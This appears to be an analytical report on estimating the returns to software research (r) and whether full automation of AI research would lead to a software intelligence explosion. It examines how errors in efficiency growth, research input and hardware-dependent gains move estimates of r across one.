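For most software, analysts know only the average rate of efficiency growth over some period. In computer vision, for instance, the available figure is a doubling every 9 months from 2012 to 2022, a total gain of roughly 10,000-fold. The model treats this as one data point, made up of the starting and ending efficiency. The noisy version of the law has four unknown constants (λ, β, θ and the size of the noise), so many combinations fit that one gain exactly. The data can only reduce the weight of combinations that would make a 10,000-fold gain unlikely, given the number of active researchers each year.

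Erdil and colleagues deliberately chose a vague prior that gives λ and β each a median of one and a 90% range of about 0.08 to 12.7. The resulting prior for r also has a median of one, with a 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5. Updating on one observation narrows the range for computer vision to 0.82 to 2.42, a surprisingly large reduction.

Some of that precision comes from another part of the prior. The team also had to set a likely initial rate of progress, and they chose one that made steady exponential growth in both efficiency and research typical. They acknowledge that this choice has a considerable effect. If progress is much slower than the prior predicts, the shortfall counts partly as evidence of diminishing returns, which lowers the estimate of r. The simple ratio is correct when growth is steady, so this prior probably moves the estimate towards that ratio. For vision, the estimate of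 1.44 is almost identical to the ratio of 1.45. In linear programming, where efficiency rose only ninefold in twenty years, the ratio is 1.51 but the estimate is 1.08, much closer to the prior's median of one.

| Software | Measure of efficiency | Research input | Simple ratio | Estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Computing time for equal play | Tests per day | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
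| Computer vision | Training compute, doubling every 9 months | Authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice needed, doubling every 11 months | Authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Linear programming | Solver efficiency, doubling every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| SAT solvers | Solver efficiency, doubling every 2 years | Authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

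The Stockfish range is a 95% interval, and the others run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and the estimate concerns how many trials the system needs. Linear programming is a standard technique for finding the best plan under fixed constraints. SAT solvers check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For all four fields, the researchers used OpenAlex, a large database of academic work, to count the different people who had published papers on the subject.

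SAT solvers have the highest r in the table, even though their efficiency doubled much more slowly than that of computer vision, because their research input grew far more slowly. Dividing each efficiency growth rate by the simple ratio shows that the number of authors grew by about 9% a year for SAT solvers and about 89% for computer vision. SAT solvers also have the only range in the table that lies entirely above one, but the estimate of their efficiency growth is rough. Erdil's team combined the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with a study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

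Epoch AI adds that an r of one is not always the right threshold for these fields. Halving the number of trials a method needs to learn, or the computing power needed to train a vision model, does not necessarily double the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run.

### Language models and paper counts

Ho and Whitfill used the same Bayesian method for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They say they measured research input by the number of papers, which gives more weight to productive researchers than a count of people would, but Chan and colleagues describe the same measure as a count of unique authors. For language models, Ho and Whitfill used papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning.

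For language models, the central estimate of r is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. The interval for reinforcement learning is wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues report that all three central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The earlier work estimated r at 1.44 for computer vision using the same OpenAlex labels, so an apparently minor change in the input data may change r by more than a tenth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also lists a central estimate of 1.2 from researchers at Forethought, based on computer vision.

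Taken at face value, the language model estimate is the best evidence for an explosion among these results, because it concerns the most relevant technology and its whole interval lies above one. But that interval leaves out an important source of error, the published uncertainty in the growth rate of efficiency, which the previous section described. The calculation treats this rate as known, at about threefold a year for language models. The computer vision estimate also treats its growth rate as known. Ho and Whitfill also have to assume that efficiency grew at a constant rate, and they consider the evidence for this quite weak.

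The exponents λ and β are even less certain than their ratio. In the earlier work on computer vision, the 90% range for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0. Its median is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call exponents like this unrealistic, but hope that errors in λ and β largely cancel in the ratio.

Even if r is above 1, the speed of an explosion remains uncertain because it depends on λ − β. Chan and colleagues average the exponents across Ho and Whitfill's three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency after full automation would take about 76% as long as the last. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, each would take about 91% as long.

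### Estimates from company data

Paper counts miss much of the work behind language models because many people at AI companies train models without publishing. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff and computing power, and others have also used company data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats research input as a mixture of human labour, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that help with research. The mixture's growth rate is the average of the three growth rates, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff numbers and computing power have both grown roughly threefold a year. Efficiency has also grown about threefold a year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or one.

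*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* counts only staff, whose numbers grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.86 a year. With efficiency growing at 0.92, r is 1.07.

Ho and Whitfill estimate r at 1.89, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 1. Both assume that efficiency triples each year, so the difference comes mostly from how they measure research input. Cunningham and colleagues use company resources, which have grown faster than the number of language model papers that Ho and Whitfill use, so the same software progress appears as a lower return on research.

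The company estimates use the simple ratio, which overestimated r almost threefold for Stockfish, and they cover only a few years of very rapid expansion. Cunningham's team had no figures for how companies divide their spending among the three inputs, and assumed that AI assistance was still a small part of the total. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is below one unless efficiency growth has sped up too.

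### How errors in research input affect r

Errors in measuring research input affect the estimate of r only if they change the input's measured growth rate. An analyst who always counts half of the relevant researchers will still get the right growth rate, and so the right r. The estimate is too low if measured input grows faster than true input, and too high if it grows more slowly.

Work borrowed from other fields is one likely source of error. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information around layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. A count of language researchers leaves that work out. Suppose the number of language researchers rises from 100 to 800 while 400 people in neighbouring fields contribute throughout. The narrow count, of language researchers alone, doubles three times, while the full count rises from 500 to 1,200, or about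 1.26 doublings. If efficiency doubled three times over the same period, r would be 1 by the narrow count and about 2.4 by the full one. The bias would go the other way if the neighbouring fields had grown faster than language research.

The same problem arises in deciding how broadly to define a field. Research input for a chess engine could mean the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world working on programs that play games. In a new field, as Erdil and colleagues point out, the narrow group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so narrow counts tend to give a lower r. But a count that is too broad would make r too high by including a large, slowly growing body of irrelevant work. Most computer vision papers, for example, contribute nothing to language models.

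Estimates based on company data leave out academic research, even though AI companies use academic ideas. The companies' staff and computing power have probably grown faster than those of universities, so including academic research would slow the measured growth of input and raise r. Ho and Whitfill think this is a reason to suspect that the true value is higher than their estimates. But they add that ideas from outside the big companies may be less useful because they often fail to work at the scale of the largest models. If so, academic research should count for less, and the correction would be small.

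Staff numbers can also mislead because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, a company's total headcount is not the same as its number of researchers. If a company hires sales and support staff faster than researchers, headcount overstates the growth of its research input, which makes estimates of r too low. Estimates are also too low if new researchers in a fast-growing field are less productive on average than existing ones. For language models, paper counts probably err in the opposite direction. If unpublished company research has grown faster than the published literature, paper counts understate the growth of research input and make estimates of r too high.

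Counting only people also leaves out computing power. Researchers have far more of it for experiments than they did a decade ago, and some of the progress credited to them came from those extra experiments. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias estimates of r upwards, because computing power would not grow during an explosion on fixed hardware. Correcting for this would move r in the opposite direction from the corrections for academia and borrowed ideas, and nobody has measured any of these effects well enough to say which is largest.

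Data rarely settle which measure of research input is best, although the right one should predict progress better than the others. When Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to the whole US economy, they estimated an r of about 0.25, far below any of their central estimates for software. Even with more than sixty years of data, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity (p ≈ 0.13). For language models, analysts have only one average growth rate to work from, so they can't even run the test.

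## How large an efficiency error would move r across one?

For language models, estimating r mostly comes down to dividing one growth rate by another. Growth rates and doubling times are inversely proportional, so the division also works with doubling times, turned upside down:

r = T_E / T_A

T_E is the doubling time of research input, and T_A is the doubling time of efficiency. The break-even doubling time is the value of T_A at which r equals one, and it always equals T_E.

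A percentage error in the efficiency growth rate produces the same percentage error in r. An error in the doubling time moves r in the opposite direction, so an estimate of 10 months when the true value is 8 makes r 20% too low. The growth rates must also be logarithmic. Erdil and colleagues divided yearly percentages to get their simple ratio of 2.4 for Stockfish. If those are ordinary percentages, the logarithmic rates are 0.44 and 0.21, and the ratio is 2.1.

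### Break-even at OpenAI

Ho and Whitfill's estimate from company data shows how small an error can move r across one. They treat research input as a combination of OpenAI's staff and computing power from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of about 0.85), and spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of about 1.3).

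Combining the two requires a weight for each. Ho and Whitfill assume competitive markets, in which an input's share of the research budget also indicates how much it contributes: with a share of 0.67, 1% more computing power yields 0.67% more research. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, which puts the share of computing power at 59%. Counting only research staff, including their equity and taking a broader view of research spending raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use the average:

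g_E = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Research input grows at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year, which is about 3.2-fold a year or a doubling every 7.2 months. Ho and Whitfill put the rate for efficiency at 1.1, which is threefold a year or a doubling every 7.6 months. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

Taken literally, this predicts a fizzle, even before Ho and Whitfill's further cut for experiment compute that stops growing. But the estimate is only about ten days from the break-even doubling time. r would be one if efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, an increase of less than 5% in the logarithmic rate. Nobody measures efficiency growth that precisely. Patel and Han's retraining experiment has one of the narrowest published ranges, and its logarithmic rate is still uncertain by about 11% in each direction.

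### From an interval in months to an interval in r

Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 8 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Dividing the break-even time of 7.2 months by this estimate gives an r of 0.90, and the interval gives a range from 0.52 to 1.44. The range and the probabilities below are this report's own calculations and were not published in either study.

Estimating the probability that r exceeds one requires an assumption about how the uncertainty in the doubling time is distributed. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve, is reasonable because doubling times can't be negative and the interval stretches further above 8 months than below it. If 5 and 14 months mark the ends of the central 95%, the median is 8.4 months, which matches the study's unrounded estimate. There is then about a 29% chance that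 efficiency doubles faster than every 7.2 months, which would put r above one. Centring the curve on 8 months gives 35%.

On the efficiency evidence, a fizzle is roughly twice as likely as an explosion, provided that research input really doubles every 7.2 months and the published interval is wide enough, which it probably isn't. The wider limits from Ho's later calculation, 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year, give a range for r of 0.35 to 3.6. If the median stays at 8.4 months, the chance that r exceeds one rises to about 40%, although the new calculation gives no evidence that software is improving faster. The chance rises because the central estimate of r is just below one, so greater uncertainty moves the probability towards 50%.

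### Errors in both growth rates

Research input is uncertain too. Since ln r = ln g_A − ln g_E, the errors combine as follows:

Var(ln r) = Var(ln g_A) + Var(ln g_E) − 2 Cov(ln g_A, ln g_E)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if an analyst who overestimates one growth rate is likely to overestimate the other. The formula is exact for distributions of any shape because it uses logarithms.

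Because the formula squares the standard deviations, the larger one dominates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, efficiency growth has a median of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.40 on the logarithmic scale. Input growth ranges from 0.64 to 1.15, with every value on a logarithmic scale equally likely, which works out to a standard deviation of 0.17. If the two are independent, as the paper assumes, the standard deviation of ln r is

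√(0.40² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.43

About 85% of the variance comes from efficiency growth. With a central r of 1.07, the formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 2.5 and a 56% chance that r exceeds one. The short formula works nearly as well here as the paper's own simulation of 200,000 random draws, which gives 0.45 to 2.52 and 56%.

Tadepalli's standard deviation of 0.40, however, is an average of the spreads of four estimates, so it ignores how far apart the estimates are. They run from 0.09 to 1.17. Drawing from one estimate at a time, with the same weights, gives much the same chance of an r above one, about 57%. But a sixth of those draws come from the 0.09 estimate and almost never exceed one. Without that estimate, the chance would be about 69%.

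The covariance is harder to estimate, and even its sign is unclear. Gundlach and colleagues argue from their retraining experiments that growth in computing power may explain most of the measured gains in efficiency, because the largest innovations save more at larger scales. To convert these gains into a yearly rate, they assume that the computing power used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. If it grows faster, efficiency growth is higher than they estimate, but research input has probably grown faster too, so the two errors would partly cancel in r.

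Other methods can produce the opposite pattern. When analysts compare benchmark scores, they attribute to software any progress that computing power doesn't explain. If they overestimate the growth of computing power, they therefore underestimate efficiency growth. If they also use the same figures to measure research input, they overestimate input growth, and both errors lower the estimate of r.

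With Tadepalli's figures, a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors would narrow the interval for r to between 0.54 and 2.1, and a correlation of −0.5 would widen it to between 0.40 and 2.9. The chance that r is above one would stay between 55% and 58%, because the central estimate is so close to one.

### Changing the measure of research input

Random error in input growth matters much less than the choice of which inputs to count. In the OpenAI example, giving input growth a standard deviation of 0.17 around 1.15 raises the chance that r exceeds one only from 29% to 32%. Counting staff alone, at Tadepalli's rate of 0.86, lengthens the break-even doubling time from 7.2 to 9.7 months. With the same 5-to-14-month interval for the efficiency doubling time, the chance that r exceeds one is then 71%.

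The table applies three rates of input growth to a range of efficiency estimates. The lowest estimate, 0.64, is the bottom of Tadepalli's range. Tadepalli chose it, rather than measuring it, to be as far below the baseline on a log scale as 1.15 is above it.

| Efficiency estimate | Logarithmic rate | r if input grows at 0.64 | r at 0.86 | r at 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models retrained | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
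| Gundlach and colleagues, retraining with extrapolation | 0.74 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Ho and colleagues, fitted scaling law | 0.99 | 1.55 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| *The Price of Progress*, running costs | 1.17 | 1.83 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, benchmark index | 1.77 | 2.77 | 2.06 | 1.54 |
| Ho's judgement in early 2026 | 2.30 | 3.59 | 2.67 | 2.00 |
| Break-even doubling time | | 13.0 months | 9.7 months | 7.2 months |

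Two of the six estimates are above one in some columns and below it in others. Patel and Han's result stays below one throughout, and the three fastest estimates stay above it, though *The Price of Progress* exceeds it by only 2% in the last column. At 1.15, the benchmark index would have to overstate efficiency growth by more than half for the true r to be below one. Its published range, from no growth to 50-fold growth a year, easily allows for an error that large.

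A broader definition of research staff would affect r more than all of these differences. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. At that rate, the break-even doubling time is more than three years, and even Patel and Han's estimate gives an r of 2.2. But few people would accept sector-wide growth as the denominator for progress at the leading companies, where staff and computing power have grown much faster.

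Even within Ho and Whitfill's method, several reasonable changes move r across one or close to it. They write in the same article that AI companies are "almost doubling" their staff each year, which is slower than the 2.3-fold growth they use in their calculation. If OpenAI's staff exactly doubled each year, r would be 1.00.

The weight on computing power matters less. At 59%, the lower of their two figures, r is 0.99, and at 75% it is 0.93. r exceeds one only if the weight is below 56%. But a constant weight is hard to reconcile with the growth rates. If spending on computing power grows 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, computing power's share of the budget rises unless pay per employee grows by nearly 60% a year.

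More recent figures for OpenAI point to slower input growth. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a November 2026 finding that the company's spending on computing power is growing threefold a year. Fortune (2026) relays a report that OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Treating that expansion as one year's growth, with the other assumptions unchanged, gives input growth of 0.93, a break-even doubling time of 9.0 months and an r of 1.19. According to the same Epoch AI finding, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. With staff growth kept at 0.85, that would lower r to 0.91.

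These inputs only approximate the quantities in the formula. The planned hires at OpenAI include product and sales staff, and Epoch AI warns that its staff counts include support roles and don't follow a consistent definition. Its figures for computing power mostly come from reported cloud bills, a proxy for the chip time that companies buy. A dollar also buys more computing power each year. If hardware improves 1.3-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli cites, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply input growth of 1.33, and r falls to 0.83.

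AI assistance could lower r further. An October 2026 analysis listed by Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month, a logarithmic growth rate of 8.3 a year. If agents accounted for just 5% of research input, that input would grow at about 1.5 a year instead of 1.15, and r would fall to 0.73 unless efficiency growth had also sped up. Growth in agent use that fast can't last long, so 0.73 is not a reliable long-run estimate.

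### Mismatched periods and unsteady growth

The worked example also combines growth rates from different periods. The models behind the 8-month estimate date from 2012 to 2023, while the OpenAI figures start in November 2022, so the two overlap by about a year. Tadepalli's calculation has a similar problem, since its staff figures mostly begin in late 2022 and its main source on efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. Tadepalli acknowledges that the ratio is mismatched.

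Recent efficiency estimates match the period of the OpenAI figures more closely and give a higher r. The benchmark index covers 2023 to 2025 and implies an r of 1.54. But these estimates are much less precise. The index's range of 1-fold to 50-fold a year allows any r from zero to 3.4. The 80% interval around Ho's judgement for early 2026, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, gives an r between 0.60 and 3.4.

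Even with perfectly matched periods, the ratio equals r only if efficiency grows at a steady rate. The law of motion shows how far off it can be. Taking logarithms of both sides and differentiating gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λg_E − βg_A

and, after dividing by βg_E and rearranging,

r = g_A/g_E + [d(ln g_A)/dt] / (βg_E)

The second term is zero when efficiency growth is steady. When growth is speeding up, the term is positive and the simple ratio is too low, and the reverse holds when growth is slowing down. Suppose β is one, close to the average across Ho and Whitfill's three fields of AI, and the efficiency growth rate itself rises by 10% a year, from 1.1 to 1.21. With input growth of 1.15, the correction adds about 0.09 and raises r from 0.96 to 1.04. If the growth rate instead fell by 10% a year, the correction would lower r to 0.87. The correction doubles if β is one half.

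A change of 10% a year would be very hard to detect in the existing data. If efficiency growth sped up after 2023, the worked example understates r because it uses an outdated efficiency rate and omits the correction for acceleration.

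## Which efficiency gains count when hardware is fixed?

An exact growth rate can still give the wrong r if it measures the wrong kind of efficiency. The feedback loop depends on how much research a company gets from each unit of computing power it uses to run AI systems, but most of the data measure training efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill explain in a footnote that the assumption that the automated workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency holds exactly for runtime efficiency. It holds for training efficiency only if effective research labour rises in proportion to training compute. Doubling the training compute would have to produce AI systems that do twice as much research on the same chips.

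Suppose instead that each doubling of training efficiency gives m doublings of effective research labour. The workforce is then E = cA^m, where A now stands for training efficiency, and the law of motion becomes

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(mλ−β)

Growth accelerates if mλ is greater than β, so the loop's r is m times the r that analysts estimate from training data. Ho and Whitfill's condition is the case where m = 1.

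The break-even doubling time is also multiplied by m. With the OpenAI figures, it is 3.6 months if m is 0.5, 7.2 months if m is 1, and 14.4 months if m is 2. The 95% interval for the efficiency doubling time of language models runs from about 5 to 14 months. Every doubling time in that interval implies a fizzle if m is 0.5 and an explosion if m is 2, though 14 months is only just short enough for an explosion. Published arguments support values of m from 0.5 to 2.5.

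### Running costs alone

The most cautious approach is to ignore any gain in capability and count only the fall in the compute needed to run a model. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden do this in an appendix to *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They rely on DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which found that developers make the best use of a training budget by increasing model size and training data in equal proportion.

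Suppose better software lets a model Z times smaller match an old one. Each token then takes 1/Z as much compute to process, in training and in use. The smaller model also needs 1/Z as much training data, so training compute falls by a factor of Z² while runtime compute falls by a factor of Z. Runtime efficiency therefore doubles half as often as training efficiency, and m is 0.5. Improvements that don't shrink the model may reduce training and runtime compute equally, which would make m one.

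Davidson and Houlden start from an r of about 1.4 for computer vision. Applying the two values of m gives 0.7 and 1.4, and they settle on about 1. They then raise this to between 1 and 2, because developers can also run models with less compute in ways that data on training efficiency don't capture. These include sending easy tasks to smaller models, removing parameters from a trained model, storing numbers less precisely and reusing earlier calculations. Davidson and Houlden have no measured growth rate for these methods, so the increase is a judgement.

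*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes one such improvement, multi-query attention, which was introduced in 2019 and reduces the memory a language model needs. It saved no training compute when Josephson's team tested it on a small model, so an index of training efficiency would not count it. But it became an important part of several large models as memory grew scarce.

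Developers don't have to follow the Chinchilla rule either. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts the compute used to run a model as well as the compute used to train it. On that basis, developers who plan to draw many answers from a model should train a much smaller one on much more data. A company with a huge automated workforce would draw many answers from its models, so 0.5 is only a rough guide to how its training gains would affect the compute needed to run them.

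### Converting capability into parallel copies

A company can also use better training software to build a better model, and counting only the compute needed to run a model leaves this out. Davidson and Houlden therefore convert capability gains into an equivalent number of parallel copies, following Forethought's convention.

In their accounting, a doubling of training efficiency helps in two ways. The same chips can train a model with twice the effective compute, meaning physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency. That model does more useful work for each unit of running compute, which is worth N doublings of copies. With the old software, a model that good would also have been larger by a factor of √2. Avoiding this extra size is worth another half a doubling, so

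m = N + 0.5

This sum is valid only if N already accounts for the extra compute needed to run a larger model. Otherwise, the extra half counts the same saving twice.

Davidson and Houlden report estimates of m of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. They give the experiments more weight and choose m = 2, which doubles their estimate of r from 1.4 to 2.8.

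*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports a result that fits the lower figure. It trained game-playing systems and varied how far each one searched ahead during play. On a 9-by-9 board, systems trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth as much compute during play. That gives an N of log 15/log 10, or about 1.2, and adding one half gives 1.7.

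Board games are very different from AI research. The trade stops once a system plays without searching, because there is no search left to cut. More search also helps a given system only over a limited range. A single player thinking for longer differs from many researchers working in parallel, who may repeat each other's work. Studies of people also can't show how much more able a model becomes when its training compute doubles, so an analyst has to assume the size of that gain.

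Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess that helps show what these values of m would require. It suggests that a tenfold rise in effective compute could provide three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among human professionals. That rise in rank would be like replacing the 1,000th-best software engineer with the 50th-best.

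Copies and speed together multiply the workforce by 3.75. For m to equal one, the total multiplier has to reach 10, so a team of the better engineers would have to be worth a team of the old ones about 2.7 times as large. That seems easy to believe. For m to equal two, the total has to reach 100, and the old team would have to be about 27 times as large. Large teams duplicate work, so with Davidson and Houlden's median λ of 0.6, having 27 times as many researchers multiplies useful labour by only about seven. That makes the requirement less extreme than it sounds, but it is still a strong claim about the difference between two very good engineers.

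Ho and Whitfill doubt that anyone knows whether this correction raises or lowers r. If intelligence matters a great deal in research, r should be higher. But software has probably improved much more slowly when measured by intelligence than by effective compute, which would lower r. They also point out that unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would achieve very little, so copies can't always substitute for capability. Tadepalli's model avoids a single exchange rate between capability and efficiency by giving them separate thresholds.

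### Progress after pretraining

Davidson and Houlden raise r by about another 45% to account for post-training methods, which include fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting and training in step-by-step reasoning. They don't derive this number. Elsewhere in the paper they make almost the same adjustment for these methods, shortening the efficiency doubling time from 8 or 9 months to 6. They also warn that returns may diminish sharply if the underlying model doesn't improve.

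The increase could be too small. The Epoch AI newsletter lists an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training makes models three times as efficient each year, though Anthropic gave no reasoning for it. Combined with a threefold yearly gain from pretraining, that would double both the logarithmic growth rate and r.

But some post-training gains require a lot of compute when the model runs, and reasoning models are the main example. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would, and note that it made them substantially more expensive to run. If a model takes ten times as long on each task, a fixed set of chips can complete only a tenth as many tasks in the same time. Analysts who count the full tenfold gain without accounting for the extra running compute overstate how much research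 the chips can do.

Post-training progress also took extra research. If the group working on it has grown faster than the rest of the field, counting them would raise the growth of research input and cancel part of the increase in r.

### Gains that grow with hardware

Researchers' computing power grew throughout the period these estimates cover. If some of the measured software gains came from using old ideas on more hardware, those gains would not recur on a fixed stock of chips, and r should be lower.

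Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured how much training compute each version needed to reach the same loss. A better arrangement of normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, reduced this compute by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44. Different learning rate schedules made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. Four changes made since 2017 would have reduced compute by a factor of 3.55 if their separate effects multiplied, but together they reduced it by only 1.33.

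The team then trained models of different sizes, with up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each design and fitted the curve

L − L₀ = K C^(−s)

L is the loss, L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, C is training compute, and K is a constant. The exponent s measures how quickly a design improves with more compute. It was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer, and 0.067 for the LSTM.

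Because their exponents are close, the two transformers differ by nearly the same factor at every scale. The LSTM falls further behind as scale increases, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves imply that this gap slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute.

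The switch to transformers, extrapolated to the computing power of 2017, reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 77. At the scale of 2023 the factor is 352, even if developers keep using an early, inefficient rule for balancing model size against data. Correcting that balance reduces compute by another factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6.

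In the researchers' thought experiment, developers keep the same modern design and train it with more compute each year. Their measured efficiency grows by 63% a year against an LSTM baseline but not at all against an ordinary transformer. An analyst who used the LSTM baseline would credit that growth to research, even though nobody had discovered anything. With research input growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.15 a year, this error alone would add 0.42 to r.

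### The level at which hardware is fixed

The size of the correction depends on how much hardware there is. Gundlach and colleagues find that at 10^16 arithmetic operations, which is within the range of their experiments, all the innovations together may reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, compared with 3,360 at the scale of 2023. In logarithmic terms, that is 37% as much progress, which would cut r by nearly two thirds.

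Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, J. Tillman's response to the experiments, makes the same comparison at 10^18 operations, using numbers from the first version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, and would have risen 155-fold if compute had stayed fixed. Holding compute fixed lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13 and halves r.

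Neither scale resembles the one at which an explosion would start. A company with the hardware of 2023 and the software of 2012 could have gained the full factor of 3,360 by adopting better software alone. If a company already has the hardware, an idea that works best at large scale gives it the full benefit available at its current scale at once, and fixed hardware only stops that benefit from growing further. Tadepalli's rate of 0.09 a year, which excludes gains that depend on scale, is therefore too low for such a company.

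Fixed hardware could still reduce the supply of new ideas. Davidson and Houlden suspect that each increase in scale gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, which an explosion on fixed hardware would not provide. Tillman agrees that this may be so, but thinks it could raise or lower the chance of an explosion. Past progress at constant compute was slower than analysts believed, which suggests slower progress in future. But if each scale has its own set of ideas, past progress is weak evidence of how many remain at unexplored scales. The experiments compare known designs, so they can't show how fast researchers would find new ones.

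### Objections to the scaling experiments

The extrapolation is sensitive to the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed that difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the fit correct at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or a logarithmic rate of 0.56 to 0.95 a year. The two innovations that depend on scale still accounted for most of the gain.

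Tillman thinks the experiments understate how much scale matters. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, save a factor of two at every scale. Tillman cites two studies in which the saving grows with scale. One estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations, and the other estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20.

Ho, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter, accepts that scale explains part of the measured progress but thinks better data also played an important role. By early 2026, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which Ho thinks is easier to explain by better data. If data are responsible, progress might continue on fixed hardware. Patel and Han found that better data mattered more than better recipes in small models, but gains from data can also depend on scale. Tillman describes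 a paper claiming that filtering out poor training text helps small models, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter.

Ho also identifies two errors in earlier estimates of r that bias it in opposite directions. Those estimates assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, and replacing that figure with Ho's best guess of tenfold would multiply r by about 2.1. They also attribute gains from larger training runs to research. If the second error overstates r by a factor of two, as Tillman's comparison suggests, the two errors almost cancel. Ho came to think an explosion was less likely, but did not conclude that the need for larger training runs rules it out.

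Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion about scale by reviewing earlier research and testing a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale together raised efficiency about 3.5-fold, compared with 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. Davidson objected that researchers can often predict from small experiments what will work at large scale, and that progress has not slowed even though researchers now do fewer training runs at the very largest scale. Josephson replied that leading companies' "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects that depend on scale. If so, a company that already had those chips could keep finding improvements that depend on scale after its hardware stopped growing.

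### Fixed targets in computer vision

Davidson and Houlden make their own correction for fixed hardware. They use the two doubling times estimated for image recognition, which are OpenAI's 16 months for a fixed target and Erdil and Besiroglu's 9 months. Davidson and Houlden treat the slower rate as closer to what fixed hardware would allow, so they multiply r by 9/16.

Gains that grow with scale would produce a difference like this. Suppose an old design needs 1,000 units of compute to reach an easy target and a new one needs 100. To reach a hard target, the old design needs 1,000,000 units and the new one needs 10,000. An analyst who keeps using the easy target would measure a tenfold gain from the new design, while one who switches to the hard target as models improve would measure a hundredfold gain from the same design.

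In a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay the same while performance rose. Neither method measures efficiency under those conditions, because the compute needed to reach a fixed target shrinks every year, while the compute used at a moving frontier has usually grown. The right rate probably lies between the two methods' estimates. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge part of this, noting that progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster than OpenAI's estimate.

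The data barely support the correction. The interval around the 9-month estimate runs from 4 to 25 months, so its ratio to OpenAI's 16 months could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.56. The two studies also used different methods and covered different years, and either difference might explain the gap.

### The size of each correction

The table applies each correction on its own to Ho and Whitfill's company-data estimate of 0.96.

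| Correction | Multiplies r by | Resulting r | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count running costs only | 0.5–1 | 0.48–0.96 | Scaling-law theory |
| Convert capability into copies | 1.7–2.5 | 1.6–2.4 | Small experiments and studies of people |
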